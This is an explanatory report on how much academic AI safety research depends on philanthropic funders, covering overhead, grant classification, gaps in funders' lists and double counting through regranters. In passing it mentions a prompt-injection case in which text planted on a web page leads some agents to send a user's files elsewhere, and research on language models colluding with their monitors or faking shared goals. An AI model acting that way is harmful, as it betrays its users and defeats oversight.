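# Measuring academic AI safety research's dependence on philanthropic funders

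## How money reaches a university safety lab, and what dependence means

Academic AI safety research is work by university staff and students on preventing harm from AI systems, especially advanced ones. Researchers typically look for signs that a language model is deceiving its users, or use a neural network's internal numbers to work out what it is computing. Governments, companies and universities each pay for some of this work, and universities pay for more than outsiders tend to realise. The rest comes from philanthropic funders, which are private donors, foundations and donor-advising organisations that give money without buying a product or service.

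A few of these funders began supporting AI safety when it was an obscure subject, and both admirers and critics often assume that academic research in the field would decline without them. Testing that assumption requires records of who paid whom and a definition of "dependence", since the word can refer to several things that don't always occur together.

### A lab's budget

Most university labs are small. A professor leads, and a few doctoral students and perhaps a postdoc (a researcher on a fixed-term contract after the doctorate) do most of the daily work. American universities normally pay the professor's salary for the nine-month academic year, and the professor finds outside money for the summer. Outside money also covers much of the rest, including students' stipends and tuition, the postdoc's salary, computing, and travel to conferences. Some support comes as free computing time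 or access to a company's models, and may never appear in the accounts as a sum of money.

Universities also charge grants for overhead, or "indirect costs", which covers the buildings, electricity, libraries and accountants that projects share. The US government's medical research agency spent about $26 billion of its fiscal 2023 grant money on direct research costs and $9 billion on overhead, or roughly 35 cents of overhead per dollar of research (NIH, 2025). Foundations pay much less. Coefficient Giving, the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety, limits universities to 10 cents per dollar of direct costs under its *Policy on Indirect Costs*. A $110 grant can therefore include $10 of overhead, but a $100 grant can't, because $10 is about 11% of the remaining $90. Such limits are common. Carnegie Mellon University's list for its staff gives limits of 10% for the Gates Foundation's education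 and life sciences grants, 20% for the Ford Foundation and zero for the Grable Foundation.

The university pays whatever overhead a funder doesn't cover. At Harvard, the Faculty of Arts and Sciences does this with money it would otherwise spend on other priorities, according to its guidance, *Indirect Costs*.

The university's contribution can be substantial. Suppose a lab has $600,000 a year in direct costs: four students at $90,000 each including tuition, a postdoc at $100,000, $60,000 of summer salary, $60,000 of computing and $20,000 of travel. If its real overhead matches the NIH average, the lab costs about $808,000 to run. (Medical research is expensive to house, so a computer science lab may well need less.) Coefficient Giving, as the only outside funder, would pay at most $660,000 of that, and the university would pay the other $148,000. Including the professor's academic-year salary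 of, say, $180,000, the university would pay about a third of the full cost. A list of outside grants would leave out the university's share and show only one funder.

### Gifts and sponsored awards

Universities sort most outside research money into gifts and sponsored awards. A gift has few or no contractual deliverables, and the fundraising office usually handles it. A sponsored award is a grant or contract with a defined project, budget and reporting requirements, and it goes through the research office. The University of California's *Classification of Gifts and Sponsored Awards* (2022) sets out the tests that staff at Berkeley and the other campuses use to tell them apart.

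Funding is always a sponsored award, rather than a gift, if it comes from the US federal government, involves testing the funder's proprietary materials (including software), gives the funder rights in the results, or lets the funder direct how the university releases them. If none of these conditions applies, staff weigh less decisive signs. A precise scope of work, fixed dates, a line-item budget and the return of unspent money all suggest a sponsored award, while a broad research area and an irrevocable payment suggest a gift. A request for progress reports does not help distinguish the two, since donors now routinely ask for them.

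A funder's name for a payment does not determine how the university classifies it. The university warns its staff that private foundations almost always write "grant", even for money it will book as a gift. A grant listed on a foundation's website may therefore be recorded in Berkeley's fundraising ledger, and anyone who searches only the research office's awards will miss it. A small condition can make the support a sponsored award instead. For example, the University of California classifies support this way if the funder requires results to be released as open source, because it treats that requirement as control over its intellectual property. The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit with a small grant programme in AI safety, imposes this requirement, according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a running digest of funders from the grantmaking platform Manifund.

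A sponsored award has a proposal, a signed agreement, a responsible investigator, start and end dates, and expenditure reports, while a gift may have only a letter and a receipt. The date recorded for a gift can also differ between offices. UIDP's *Contract Accord 11* (2019), guidance on company gifts from an association of universities and companies, describes fundraising offices that record a gift when it arrives or when the donor commits to it, and research accountants who record it later, as the lab spends it. A $300,000 gift can therefore appear as one sum in one ledger and as three annual sums of $100,000 in another.

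Combining a university's fundraising and sponsored-award records creates more problems. University of California fundraising offices count private sponsored awards in their campus totals, so a foundation's award can appear in both. A university may also use gift money as its own contribution to a sponsored project, which makes the donor's money look like the university's. The Good Science Project's *Everything You Always Wanted to Know About Indirect Costs* stresses that the legal recipient of a federal grant is the institution. Tracing the money to a lab therefore also requires the investigator's name.

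UIDP cautions companies that some professors may encourage them to give money as a gift because professors can spend gifts more freely. According to Stanford University's *Gift vs. Sponsored Projects and Distinctions from Other Forms of Funding* (2022), a sponsored project pays the full overhead rate unless the university grants a waiver, while a gift pays a separate "infrastructure charge". The University of California forbids its staff to mislabel money to avoid either kind of fee.

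Fellowships fall outside both categories. Stanford normally classes money for a named student as student aid, handles it through the financial aid office and charges no overhead on it. So a doctoral student on a foundation's fellowship can work full-time in a safety lab without the foundation appearing in the lab's records of gifts and awards.

### The main philanthropic funders

Open Philanthropy changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025 (Coefficient Giving, 2025). It advises donors and directs their money, mainly that of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, whose foundation is Good Ventures. AI safety is one of about a dozen causes it supports, but Coefficient Giving is by far the field's biggest funder.

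Jaan Tallinn, who made his name with Skype, has given money through the Survival and Flourishing Fund since 2019. Part-time recommenders advise the fund on its grants, and Moskovitz joined Tallinn as a second funder in 2026. Schmidt Sciences, the science foundation of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, concentrates on academic research and runs an AI safety programme among many others. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, has made research grants and funded PhD fellowships, though it paused the fellowships in autumn 2026. The Long-Term Future Fund grew out of the effective altruism movement in 2017 and made mostly small grants, many of them to individuals. It closed in August 2026, and its parent organisation opened the Transformative AI Fund in its place. Manifund's bulletin covers many more funders, including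 the OpenAI Foundation, which had not published a list of its AI grants by November 2026.

Ohio State University is a useful example of what these funders mean to a working professor. Its foundation-relations office briefed faculty on Schmidt Sciences and Coefficient Giving in March 2026, and TDAI's *Event Recap* (2026), from the university's data analytics institute, records grants that faculty had already won. Three of them shared $500,000 from Schmidt Sciences for AI safety research. Another had $92,364 for work on the safety of language models while they are in use, enough to support about one student for a year in the invented lab above. Coefficient Giving had awarded Ohio State faculty more than $800,000 for topics such as unintended behaviour by AI agents and collusion between language models and the systems that monitor them.

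### What counts as AI safety

Suppose a professor wants $500,000 to study AI agents that read web pages on a user's behalf. An attacker can plant text on a page telling the agent to send the user's files elsewhere, and some agents will obey. The project would train agents to ignore such text. A safety funder could classify this as work on making agents follow their users' intentions. A machine learning programme could call it robustness, meaning that a system keeps working on inputs designed to break it. A computer security programme could call it a defence against an attack. The students, experiments and papers would be the same in all three cases.

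Whether a project is classified as safety research changes any funding total. For example, a department might have $2 million of philanthropic money and $500,000 of government money for work that everyone agrees to call safety, which makes philanthropy's share 80%. If three projects like the one above were also counted, each with $500,000 from a government security programme, the share would drop to 50%, even though no funder had changed the amount it gave.

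Programme names are also an unreliable way to identify safety research. Schmidt Sciences used to call its programme "AI Safety Science" and now calls it "Science of Trustworthy AI". AI Forge, a joint programme of the US defence research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation, funds university research on interpretability, control, robustness and assurance, in awards of about $1.5 million over one year. Much of this work is safety research by most definitions, but a search for "safety" in current programme titles would find neither programme. If government programmes generally favour words like "robustness" and "assurance", a narrow definition of the field will make philanthropy look more important than it is. A definition that includes all of computer security would shrink philanthropy's share to almost nothing, but that figure would be little guide to how much the labs that study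 deception in language models depend on it.

### Three meanings of dependence

Funding share is the fraction of a lab's or field's total support that comes from one funder or one type of funder. It is the figure people usually quote and the simplest to state, but it depends heavily on what the total includes. In the lab budget above, the share is 100% if the total excludes what the university pays and about two-thirds if it doesn't.

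Concentration is the degree to which a lab's funding comes from a few funders, whatever their type. A lab funded entirely by one government agency is as concentrated as possible, even though it takes no philanthropic money. A lab funded entirely by ten foundations might be fairly safe if any one of them stopped funding it.

Counting funders is a poor guide to dependence, because one person can finance several of them. Moskovitz supplied a little under half of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round in 2026, on top of his giving through Coefficient Giving. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, reported that Moskovitz and Tuna's fortune had supplied most of the money Coefficient Giving has given away. Coefficient Giving objects to being equated with Good Ventures, saying this was once a fair assumption but is "not quite true anymore".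 The objection has some force, since it now runs funds with many donors.

Separate donors can also share the same financial risk. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, written for other grantmakers, Manifund founder Austin Chen (2026) suspects that both Tallinn's and Moskovitz's wealth depends heavily on AI. The dependence is explicit for newer donors such as Anthropic's seven co-founders, who say they will give away 80% of their equity in the company, according to KQED's *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. If AI shares collapsed, these donors would all have less to give at once. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* raises this danger about the whole next wave of safety funding. Such gifts are philanthropy by the usual definition, but they are also, in a fairly plain sense, AI industry money.

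Replaceability is how much of a funder's support others would provide if it stopped. Financial records can't show this, because it depends on something that hasn't happened. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, made a claim about replaceability when he told Smith that Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit that Coefficient Giving supports, "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support". He may be right, but he was speaking as Redwood's funder. His claim also may not apply to university labs, which can often fall back on tuition income and tenured staff that a nonprofit lacks.

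Two labs can rely on a foundation for the same share of their funding but differ in how much of that money they could replace. Suppose two labs, Alder and Birch, each spend $1 million a year and get $600,000 of it, or 60%, from the same foundation. Alder's head is a tenured professor who works on the web-page problem above. If the foundation left, she could get $300,000 for the project from a government security programme, and her department could put some of the students into paid teaching posts worth another $150,000. Together these would replace three-quarters of the lost money. Birch's head is a research scientist whose own salary comes out of the grant. He studies whether a future AI system might pretend to share its trainers' goals, which no government programme near him covers, and his department has no obligation to support him. He would find only $60,000, a tenth of what he lost,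 and then probably look for another job.

Financial dependence is different from influence over findings. A lab could get all its outside funding from one donor and still publish whatever it found, while a company that paid 5% of the budget in return for the right to review drafts might have far more say over the results. Columbia University bars donors from directing research "towards particular results or point of view", and other universities have similar rules. Funders can still have influence under such rules, since a professor may pick next year's topic with a renewal in mind, and a funder shapes a field by choosing which proposals to pay for. Detecting that kind of influence would require comparing what labs study and conclude under different funders, which payment records do not show.

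### Why the question is disputed

In November 2025 the argument over who funds AI safety moved from the field's own forums into national politics. David Sacks, a venture capitalist then advising President Trump on AI and cryptocurrency, wrote on X that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" had caused Americans' distrust of AI. Roytburg (2025), in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*, described Sacks as alleging a $1 billion plot by a few billionaires from effective altruism, a movement that urges people to use evidence and reason to do as much good as they can with their money and careers. As evidence that money had changed public opinion, Sacks cited polling in which 83% of respondents in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39% in the United States.

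Sacks drew on the work of Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher of technology culture who has spent years mapping organisations concerned with catastrophic risk from AI. Her map has hundreds of entries, including university labs. She traces much of the money to a small group of donors that includes Moskovitz, Tallinn, the Ethereum creator Vitalik Buterin, and Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022. By her account, they put more than $1 billion into studying or reducing existential risk from AI, with Open Philanthropy by far the largest source. She concludes that donors, rather than grassroots supporters, built the movement.

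Days before Open Philanthropy changed its name, a spokesperson told Roytburg that AI has enormous potential for science and growth but also poses unprecedented risks, a view the spokesperson said leaders across the political spectrum share. The organisation supports "thoughtful nonpartisan work" on those risks, the spokesperson said. This is a reasonable defence of its motives, but it doesn't address Weiss-Blatt's point about where the money comes from. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, came closer when he told Roytburg that the landscape was "more fragmented and less sinister" than his opponents claimed. But a hundred labs that have never coordinated can still all receive money from the same foundation. Adelstein's other reply was stronger. He argued that the agreement of some wealthy people about a risk is no reason to dismiss it.

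Sacks's charge is mainly about influence over public opinion. Weiss-Blatt's figures are about concentration, but they are incomplete for studying universities because the $1 billion total isn't broken down among think tanks, campaign groups, blogs and labs. Building a field is also different from sustaining it. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that tech donors had spent hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade urging elite institutions to take existential risk from AI seriously, creating a pipeline of people into AI companies, academia, think tanks and government. If so, donors mattered a great deal at the start, but a professor who came through that pipeline in 2019 may hold a government grant today.

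The quarrel has since intensified. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) reports that by September 2026 the Pentagon had posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism" and a senior defence official had called the movement's ideology dangerous. Coefficient Giving has always been open about the role of donors. Berger told Smith that safeguards for AI were a natural job for philanthropy because government would not move as fast, and Open Philanthropy's (2025) newsletter from the month of Sacks's post promoted an article on why AI safety needed more philanthropic money. Both camps agree that donors have mattered. In Roytburg's account of their exchange, neither gave a figure for what everyone else was paying.

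## Grant lists published by funders

Funders' own websites are the easiest place to start looking for figures. Several of the main philanthropic funders list their grants online, where anyone can read them without filing a records request. But each funder decides which grants to list, when to list them and how much to explain. The lists are therefore good evidence of the payments they include, but much weaker evidence that no others were made.

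### What a row contains

In 2025, before it was renamed Coefficient Giving, Open Philanthropy published a list of its grants that gave each one's title, recipient organisation, focus area, amount and date. For example, it listed a $615,000 grant to the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign for "Zero-knowledge Proofs for Secure AI Audits" under the focus area "Potential Risks from Advanced AI". Most grants also had a separate page with a sentence or two about their purpose.

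The recipient is normally the university, even when the money is for one professor. Open Philanthropy recorded a grant of $342,645 to Cornell University, and only the description shows that it was for Lionel Levine's research on AI alignment and safety. A $1.5 million grant to Stanford was for research led by Percy Liang, according to Longterm Wiki's *Stanford University — AI Alignment Research (2021)*, a copy of the funder's entry on an outside website. This matters for measuring dependence because losing $342,645 would barely affect Cornell's finances, but the same sum is about half a year's outside money for the invented lab with four students and a postdoc.

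Sometimes the recipient column gives a professor's name and no university. Open Philanthropy's 2025 list includes $680,000 for research on AI benchmarks, which are standard tests of what AI systems can do, and names the organisation as "Daniel Kang", a computer science professor at the University of Illinois. Anyone who searches the column for "university" will miss this grant.

Some funders leave out the grant amounts. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that the leading AI companies set up, runs a safety fund of just over $10 million. Its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* includes an Illinois project on the cybersecurity risks of AI agents and a University of Toronto project on how groups of language models punish one another for breaking rules. It gives each project's title but no dollar figure, so a reader can count the universities but not total their funding.

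### Picking out the universities

Extracting a university subtotal seems to take only a few minutes of searching the recipient column for words such as "university", "college" and "institute of technology", removing grants unrelated to AI, and adding up the rest.

The middle step causes trouble. When Open Philanthropy let visitors filter its list by university, the results for Berkeley included $550,000 for devices that chlorinate drinking water. The focus-area column is the obvious way to remove such grants, but it also removes some that belong. Open Philanthropy put an $885,000 grant to the University of Texas at Austin under "Global Catastrophic Risks", a wider heading. Its own description, which survives in Longterm Wiki's *University of Texas at Austin — AI Safety Research*, places the work within the AI focus area. (The description also calls the money a "gift", which may be a clue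 to which university office handled it.)

One page of Open Philanthropy's 2025 list has 25 grants, and the 24 with listed amounts total $27.9 million. The table gives the university subtotal under four rules for deciding what counts toward it.

| Rule | University money | Share of the $27.9 million |
|---|---|---|
| Every row with a university as recipient | $11.4 million | 41% |
| The same, but only rows with AI as the focus area | $10.5 million | 38% |
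| Every university row, plus Kang's grant and a nonprofit's grant for a Berkeley lab | $12.1 million | 43% |
| The same as the row above, minus an Oxford governance programme, MIT research on AI trends and a Berkeley training camp | $3.0 million | 11% |

Problems with names and headings change the result by only a few percentage points. The result depends more on whether to count two large grants, $5.4 million for Oxford's AI Governance Initiative and $3.6 million for the MIT research. Research on governing AI seems to belong if safety research means work on preventing harm. The MIT grant is harder to classify because measuring how fast AI is improving is not the same as making it safer. Counting the Oxford grant but excluding the MIT grant and the training camp gives $8.4 million, or 30%.

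A reasonable figure for this page of the list is between 30% and 43%, though 11% is defensible for technical work alone. These figures can't be generalized to all of Coefficient Giving's AI grants, because the 25 grants are not a random sample and a single addition could change the result. For example, Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Compute Resources for AI Safety Research* records a grant of almost $2.6 million from May 2025 that isn't on the page, and including it would raise the 41% to 46%.

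### Several years of money under one date

Liang's $1.5 million grant was meant to last three years, but the list records all of it under 2021. A chart of Stanford's funding by year would show a jump in 2021 and then nothing for two years, even though the lab might have spent a steady $500,000 a year. Because there are only a handful of large university grants in any year, a few renewals in the same year can look like a surge in funding.

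A funder and its grantee can honestly report very different amounts for the same grant. In September 2026, Coefficient Giving announced a renewal of $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks progress in the field. Epoch AI's *Funders* page lists $22,732,096 from Coefficient Giving for October 2026. This is almost exactly a third of the announced sum, so it is probably the first year's payment. An analyst who used the funder's figure for Epoch's 2026 income from this renewal would get about three times the amount on Epoch's page.

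The remedy is to divide each grant's amount by its length, but a five-column list doesn't include the length. For the older grants, the length is in the descriptions.

Listed amounts can also change years later. According to Longterm Wiki's *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)*, the funder changed the amount of a five-year, $12 million grant in April 2024, about three years after the grant's date. Copies of the list downloaded in 2022 and 2025 could therefore give different totals for 2021.

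Some entries combine several grants. Open Philanthropy used one page for two grants, totalling $2,641,368, to a Berkeley nonprofit for a training programme in alignment research. Counting the page as one grant leaves the dollar total correct but makes the number of grants too low and the average too high. Another Open Philanthropy entry, for $113,372, covers an unstated number of people "pursuing work and study" related to risks from advanced AI. Some of them may well have been doctoral students, but the entry gives no names or institutions, so none of the money can be counted in a university subtotal.

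### What Coefficient Giving chooses to publish

Coefficient Giving describes its current policy in *Our Process for Publishing Grants*. Each of its funds has a database with "the vast majority" of the grants it has made. In rare cases, the organisation leaves a grant out because publishing it could endanger the grantee or the grantee's privacy, or make the work much less effective, especially in a sensitive political or legal setting. Entries usually appear within a few months of the grant, though staff sometimes wait for the grantee to announce it first. Some entries still group similar grants, and the databases may include contracts that serve much the same purpose as grants, such as contracts for research that anyone can use.

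An earlier version of the policy, which Open Philanthropy had online in July 2025, included more of the reasoning. Some grantees lived in countries whose governments had targeted people running charitable projects. Others worked on contentious political issues, and publicity might have helped their opponents prepare. Some asked for privacy. According to the policy, communications staff drafted each grant's page, the employee who had investigated the grant approved it, and the grantee sometimes suggested corrections. A backlog could delay publication.

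Coefficient Giving's reasons for deliberately leaving some grants off its list seem sensible, and most have little to do with academic research on neural networks. The omitted grants therefore probably include less money for universities than for advocacy, such as campaigns for new AI laws, although nobody outside Coefficient Giving can check.

Two other changes matter more for universities. In 2023 Open Philanthropy stopped naming most individual recipients, and it also removed names from some older pages. The pages still list each grant's amount and focus area. A student's personal grant is now usually listed without a name, so it can't be matched to a lab.

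The second change came in mid-2025, when the organisation stopped writing a descriptive page for most grants. It had written these pages since 2012, and the old ones are still online. Outsiders can tell from them that Cornell's grant was for Levine and that Stanford's was for three years. For a newer grant, the reader often has only a title. The 2025 list includes "The University of Texas at Austin — Research on AI Safety and Computational Complexity Theory", without an amount. The title gives the topic and the institution but not whose students the money pays.

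Grant titles are an unreliable basis for analysis. *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding*, an independent October 2024 analysis of the database, sorted grants into policy and non-policy work and then into research areas, mostly by title. It concluded that most of the technical safety money went to "meta" work rather than directly to making AI systems safe, but acknowledged errors in its classification. It occasionally drew on further information about a grant, which has since become harder to find.

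### Comparing the list with the funder's own totals

Researchers can check a funder's grant list against its statements about its total giving. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, a post from September 2026, reports that it committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training people and setting up organisations to work on the problem). Manifund checked the public database in October 2026 and found 189 grants for 2025, worth $324.3 million, in Coefficient Giving's main AI fund, Navigating Transformative AI.

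The list is therefore at least $26.7 million short. The gap may be larger, because the $351 million appears to exclude AI policy, while the fund's list presumably includes some policy grants.

Some of Coefficient Giving's fieldbuilding money could easily be listed under another of its funds, which covers opportunities across global catastrophic risks and lists 43 grants worth $85.0 million for 2025. It would therefore be wrong to conclude from the $26.7 million gap that Coefficient Giving is hiding money. Together the two lists total $409.3 million, which is more than the $351 million. Manifund uses the combined figure as its estimate of Coefficient Giving's AI safety donations for the year, but that may be too high, because a fund for catastrophic risks in general can also pay for work on pandemics. Slow publication is a less convincing explanation for the gap, since the policy is to publish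 entries within a few months and more than nine months had passed since the end of 2025.

Slow publication explains much more of the gap between listed and committed funding for 2026. By Manifund's count, the AI fund had listed 75 grants for the year, worth $240.6 million, but Coefficient Giving says it committed $352 million in August alone.

Three of the missing grants are easy to identify because the funder has discussed them publicly. It gave $160 million, its largest AI safety grant ever, to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. It also gave more than $70 million over two years to Redwood Research, and $10 million towards an institute where the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman will encourage other top mathematicians to work on AI safety. The three grants total at least $240 million, about as much as all 75 listed grants combined.

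An omission this large would badly distort an estimate of the share of funding that goes to universities. If $30 million of the listed $240.6 million had gone to universities, their share would be about 12%. Adding the three missing grants would cut that to 6% if all three went elsewhere, even though universities would have received the same amount. The true share for 2026 can't be calculated until the database is up to date.

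The database's totals for past years also change. In the two weeks before October 1, 2026, the catastrophic-risk fund's total for 2025 fell from $97.0 million to $85.0 million, and Manifund suspects that the funder redated some grants or moved them to another category. The $12 million drop is larger than the university subtotal on the page of 25 grants. Over the next two weeks, the same fund's total for 2026 rose from $45.1 million to $46.3 million when one more grant appeared. Anyone who quotes a figure from the database should give the date they viewed it and preferably keep a copy.

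### Gaps in other funders' lists

The Long-Term Future Fund's public database lists 700 grants totalling $30.6 million. A payout chart from its parent organisation shows 823 grants totalling $35.5 million. So the database is missing about 123 grants, roughly one in seven, worth $4.9 million.

Manifund compared the two records and found that they agree exactly for 2025, at 20 grants and $1,156,340, so the missing grants must come from other years. Some are missing because recipients asked for privacy. In their report *April 2023*, Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023) covered a period when the fund paid out 327 grants and noted that 52 grantees, whose grants were worth $1.41 million, had asked to stay out of its public reports. If none of these grants are in the database, they account for about two-fifths of the missing grants but less than a third of the missing money.

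Grants missing from a funder's list can differ in average size from the listed ones, which makes scaling up the listed total inaccurate. The error might be small for the Long-Term Future Fund, whose missing grants average about $40,000 and listed ones about $44,000. It is larger for BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that began making grants on a large scale in 2026. On November 1 it reported 1,181 "rapid grants" worth $3.5 million, while its browsable list had 851 worth $2.09 million. The missing grants averaged around $4,300, compared with $2,500 for those on the list, so scaling up by the number of grants would give a total about $600,000 too low.

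Schmidt Sciences may be the most frustrating case for a study of universities, because it mainly funds academic research. It reported more than $10 million for a first group of 27 safety projects, or about $370,000 each. It then added 21 projects on AI systems that use extra computing time to work through an answer, without publishing a date or total for them. Manifund dated the awards to early 2026 because the University of Texas and Stanford each announced one that March. At the earlier average, the 21 projects would be worth nearly $8 million, but there's no particular reason to expect the average to hold.

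The Survival and Flourishing Fund publishes sooner and in more detail, but it lists recommendations rather than payments. On September 30 it published the results of its main 2026 round, with $64.58 million recommended. By mid-October the total was $63.13 million, and the fund warned that details could change again. It withdrew one recommendation after objecting to the recipient's public statements, although it had already paid him a smaller, earlier grant. The Future of Life Institute publishes later. It listed its eight 2025 grants, totalling $7.08 million, in July 2026, when they were presumably unlikely to change much.

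### Trace

For years, anyone who wanted a total for the whole field had to add up the big funders' databases by hand, subtract grants from one fund to another, and either guess university and government contributions or leave them out. Manifund automated much of the adding in August 2026, when it launched a public database called Trace. By November 1, Trace covered $3.5 billion of AI safety funding, more than 4,900 grants and more than 800 funders, with dated grants going back to 2007.

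Manifund lists 23 sources for its compilation and two more that it plans to add. Most are funders' own lists, including those of Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Others are tax filings, an archived copy of the grants page from Sam Bankman-Fried's defunct Future Fund, and disclosures by individual donors and by recipients. Some records come from an older database by Vipul Naik, who asked Manifund to warn users that his data is preliminary and not fully vetted. Anyone can download the whole compilation and inspect its code.

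Having the lists in one file lets a researcher search for a university across all the funders at once, and sometimes check a funder's entry against the recipient's account of the same grant. But grants missing from the sources may be missing from the compilation too. If Coefficient Giving hasn't published the Resolution grant, Trace can include it only if someone finds it elsewhere.

AI assigns most of Trace's topic tags, and Manifund cautions that they may be wrong. A title like "University of X — Robustness Research" doesn't show whether the project concerns advanced AI, self-driving cars or neither. Human readers working only from titles would also have to guess, so the problem comes more from thin records than from the software.

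The other weakness is that some amounts are estimates. When a funder doesn't report its donations, Manifund openly enters its best guess, which is surely better than zero for a funder known to give millions. These guesses can be large. For the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which pools several donors' money, Manifund reports that Trace has $47 million across 49 records, but only 9% of that, or about $4 million, consists of itemised grants.

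The other $43 million or so has no recipients attached, so it can be counted in a total but can't be used to work out the universities' share. Suppose the database had $400 million of itemised grants, with $80 million for universities, and another $100 million of lump estimates. The universities' share would be 16% of the full $500 million, assuming that none of the estimated money reached a university, or 20% of the $400 million, assuming that the unlisted grants followed the same pattern as the listed ones. Both assumptions could be badly wrong, since a fund that specialises in speed may well avoid universities because of their paperwork.

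Adding up funders' grant lists can also count the same money twice when one funder supports another. For example, Coefficient Giving awarded BlueDot $25.6 million over three years in 2025, and BlueDot makes its own grants.

### From a total for the field to a share for universities

Nirit Weiss-Blatt's figures are the most widely circulated in this dispute, but she compiles them for a different purpose. Fortune (2025) described her as documenting groups that promote strict regulation of advanced AI, or even a moratorium on it. A map of such groups includes organisations because of their views, so it may leave out a lab that works on the same technical problems as a listed one but has no visible connection to the movement.

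Secondhand accounts of her October 2026 map put her total, previously more than $1 billion, at $2.879 billion and say it combines past and projected grants. If so, it isn't comparable to Trace's $3.5 billion, because it includes money that no lab has yet spent. Manifund's bulletin lists 2025 donations and those expected in 2026 in separate columns. The OpenAI Foundation has zero in the first column and $250 million in the second. Adding the columns would credit the foundation with $250 million for AI safety before it had published any grantees' names.

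These totals include nonprofits, think tanks, training programmes, campaigners and independent researchers as well as universities, and recent growth seems to have favoured large organisations. Coefficient Giving says that, of all its grants above $20 million for catastrophic risks, it made most in 2026, a year in which it expects to commit more than $1 billion to AI safety. It wants its strongest grantees to expand, with larger computing budgets and higher salaries. A professor with four students can't usefully spend $20 million. If universities received $40 million out of $351 million in one year and $60 million out of $1 billion in the next, their share of the funder's money would fall from 11% to 6% even though their income from it rose by half.

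Even a perfect grant list would show only what fraction of philanthropic money goes to universities. Philanthropy's share of universities' safety funding also depends on how much other sources pay. Trace's sources include the UK government's AI Security Institute but no American science agency and no university's own budget. Suppose its records correctly showed $50 million a year going from philanthropic funders to university labs. The same records would fit a philanthropic share of 50% if governments, companies and the universities themselves paid another $50 million, or 10% if they paid $450 million.

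## Grants that pass through regranters and pooled funds

A funder's grant list shows only the first recipient of its money. Sometimes that recipient is a regranter, an organisation that receives money from one funder and chooses who gets it next. It may also be a pooled fund, a programme that several funders pay into and that makes awards under one name. In both cases, a university lab can depend on a donor without appearing on the donor's grant list or having the donor's name in its accounts.

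### FAR.AI's academic grants

FAR.AI, a nonprofit founded in 2022, does its own AI safety research and also makes grants to academics. The money for those grants probably came from Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, whose adviser, Open Philanthropy, recommended a grant to FAR.AI. FAR.AI then chose university researchers to support. Organisations tend to record only their direct funders and grantees, so the original donor is missing from the records after a step or two.

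Open Philanthropy recommended $12 million in June 2024 to support FAR.AI's grantmaking in technical AI safety, according to Longterm Wiki's copy of its grant entry, *FAR AI — AI Safety Regranting*. The entry names no university or professor, so a search of the recipient column for universities would find none of the $12 million.

FAR.AI's own page, *Grantmaking*, is the only one of these records that links the original funder to the final recipients. It credits Open Philanthropy with the $12 million and names four grantees. Nicholas Tomlin at Berkeley is studying how to explain the decisions of AI systems that already beat people at games like chess and Go. Wenbo Guo at UC Santa Barbara is building automated tests that attack language models. Ashwinee Panda at the University of Maryland is trying to make models' safety training harder to undo, and Florian Tramèr at ETH Zurich is examining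 several ways very capable systems could fail.

But the page doesn't list amounts or dates. The four awards would total $800,000 of the $12 million if they were $200,000 each, or $4 million if they were $1 million each. FAR.AI also supports independent researchers, so we can't assume the rest went to universities too.

A professor would normally acknowledge FAR.AI, which made the award, and not Open Philanthropy. Professors' CVs can also omit the original funder. Tramèr's lists "FAR AI, 2024" and "Open Philanthropy Project, 2024" as separate grants. The second is probably the $130,000 that Open Philanthropy gave ETH Zurich directly to test whether AI agents can carry out attacks that get past published defences. Someone counting the names on the CV would find two funders, although Open Philanthropy's money funded both grants.

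### Counting the same dollar twice

Tramèr's $130,000 grant also shows the simplest kind of double counting. Good Ventures lists the same grant on its website as *ETH Zürich — LLM Adversarial Attacks Benchmark*, dated September 2024. Adding the adviser's list to the foundation's would credit ETH Zurich with $260,000. This mistake is easy to catch because the amount, recipient and description match.

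Regranted money appears in two grant records, which list different funders, recipients and often amounts. Suppose FAR.AI gave universities $2 million of the $12 million it received from Open Philanthropy. Adding both funders' grants would give $14 million, although Open Philanthropy gave only $12 million. Removing FAR.AI's grants would correct the total but also remove the only record that universities received $2 million.

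To avoid double counting, analysts should choose the point at which they count the money before adding anything up. A total for philanthropic giving should count each dollar when it leaves the original donor, while a total for university income should count it only when it reaches a university.

Manifund warns that some money appears more than once in its table of funders, but judges that this shouldn't change the overall picture much. That is probably right for the field as a whole, but double counting could more easily distort the much smaller total for universities. The $12 million for FAR.AI's grantmaking is more than the $11.4 million that universities received in the page of 25 Open Philanthropy grants discussed earlier.

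Overlaps may also be growing as funders pay into one another's programmes. For example, the Long-Term Future Fund put about $2 million of its remaining money into the first round of Lightcone Commons, a new service through which several donors make grants together. Lightcone expects to distribute about $45 million in that round. Adding the two organisations' 2026 spending would count the $2 million twice.

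### Services from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative

A lab can also receive help that never enters its university's accounts. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) is a nonprofit that gives university researchers services as well as money. Open Philanthropy gave it $70,000 in October 2023 to take more researchers into its university collaboration programme in 2024. The funder describes BERI's support as "difficult or impossible to obtain through normal university channels", as quoted in Longterm Wiki's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — University Collaboration Program*.

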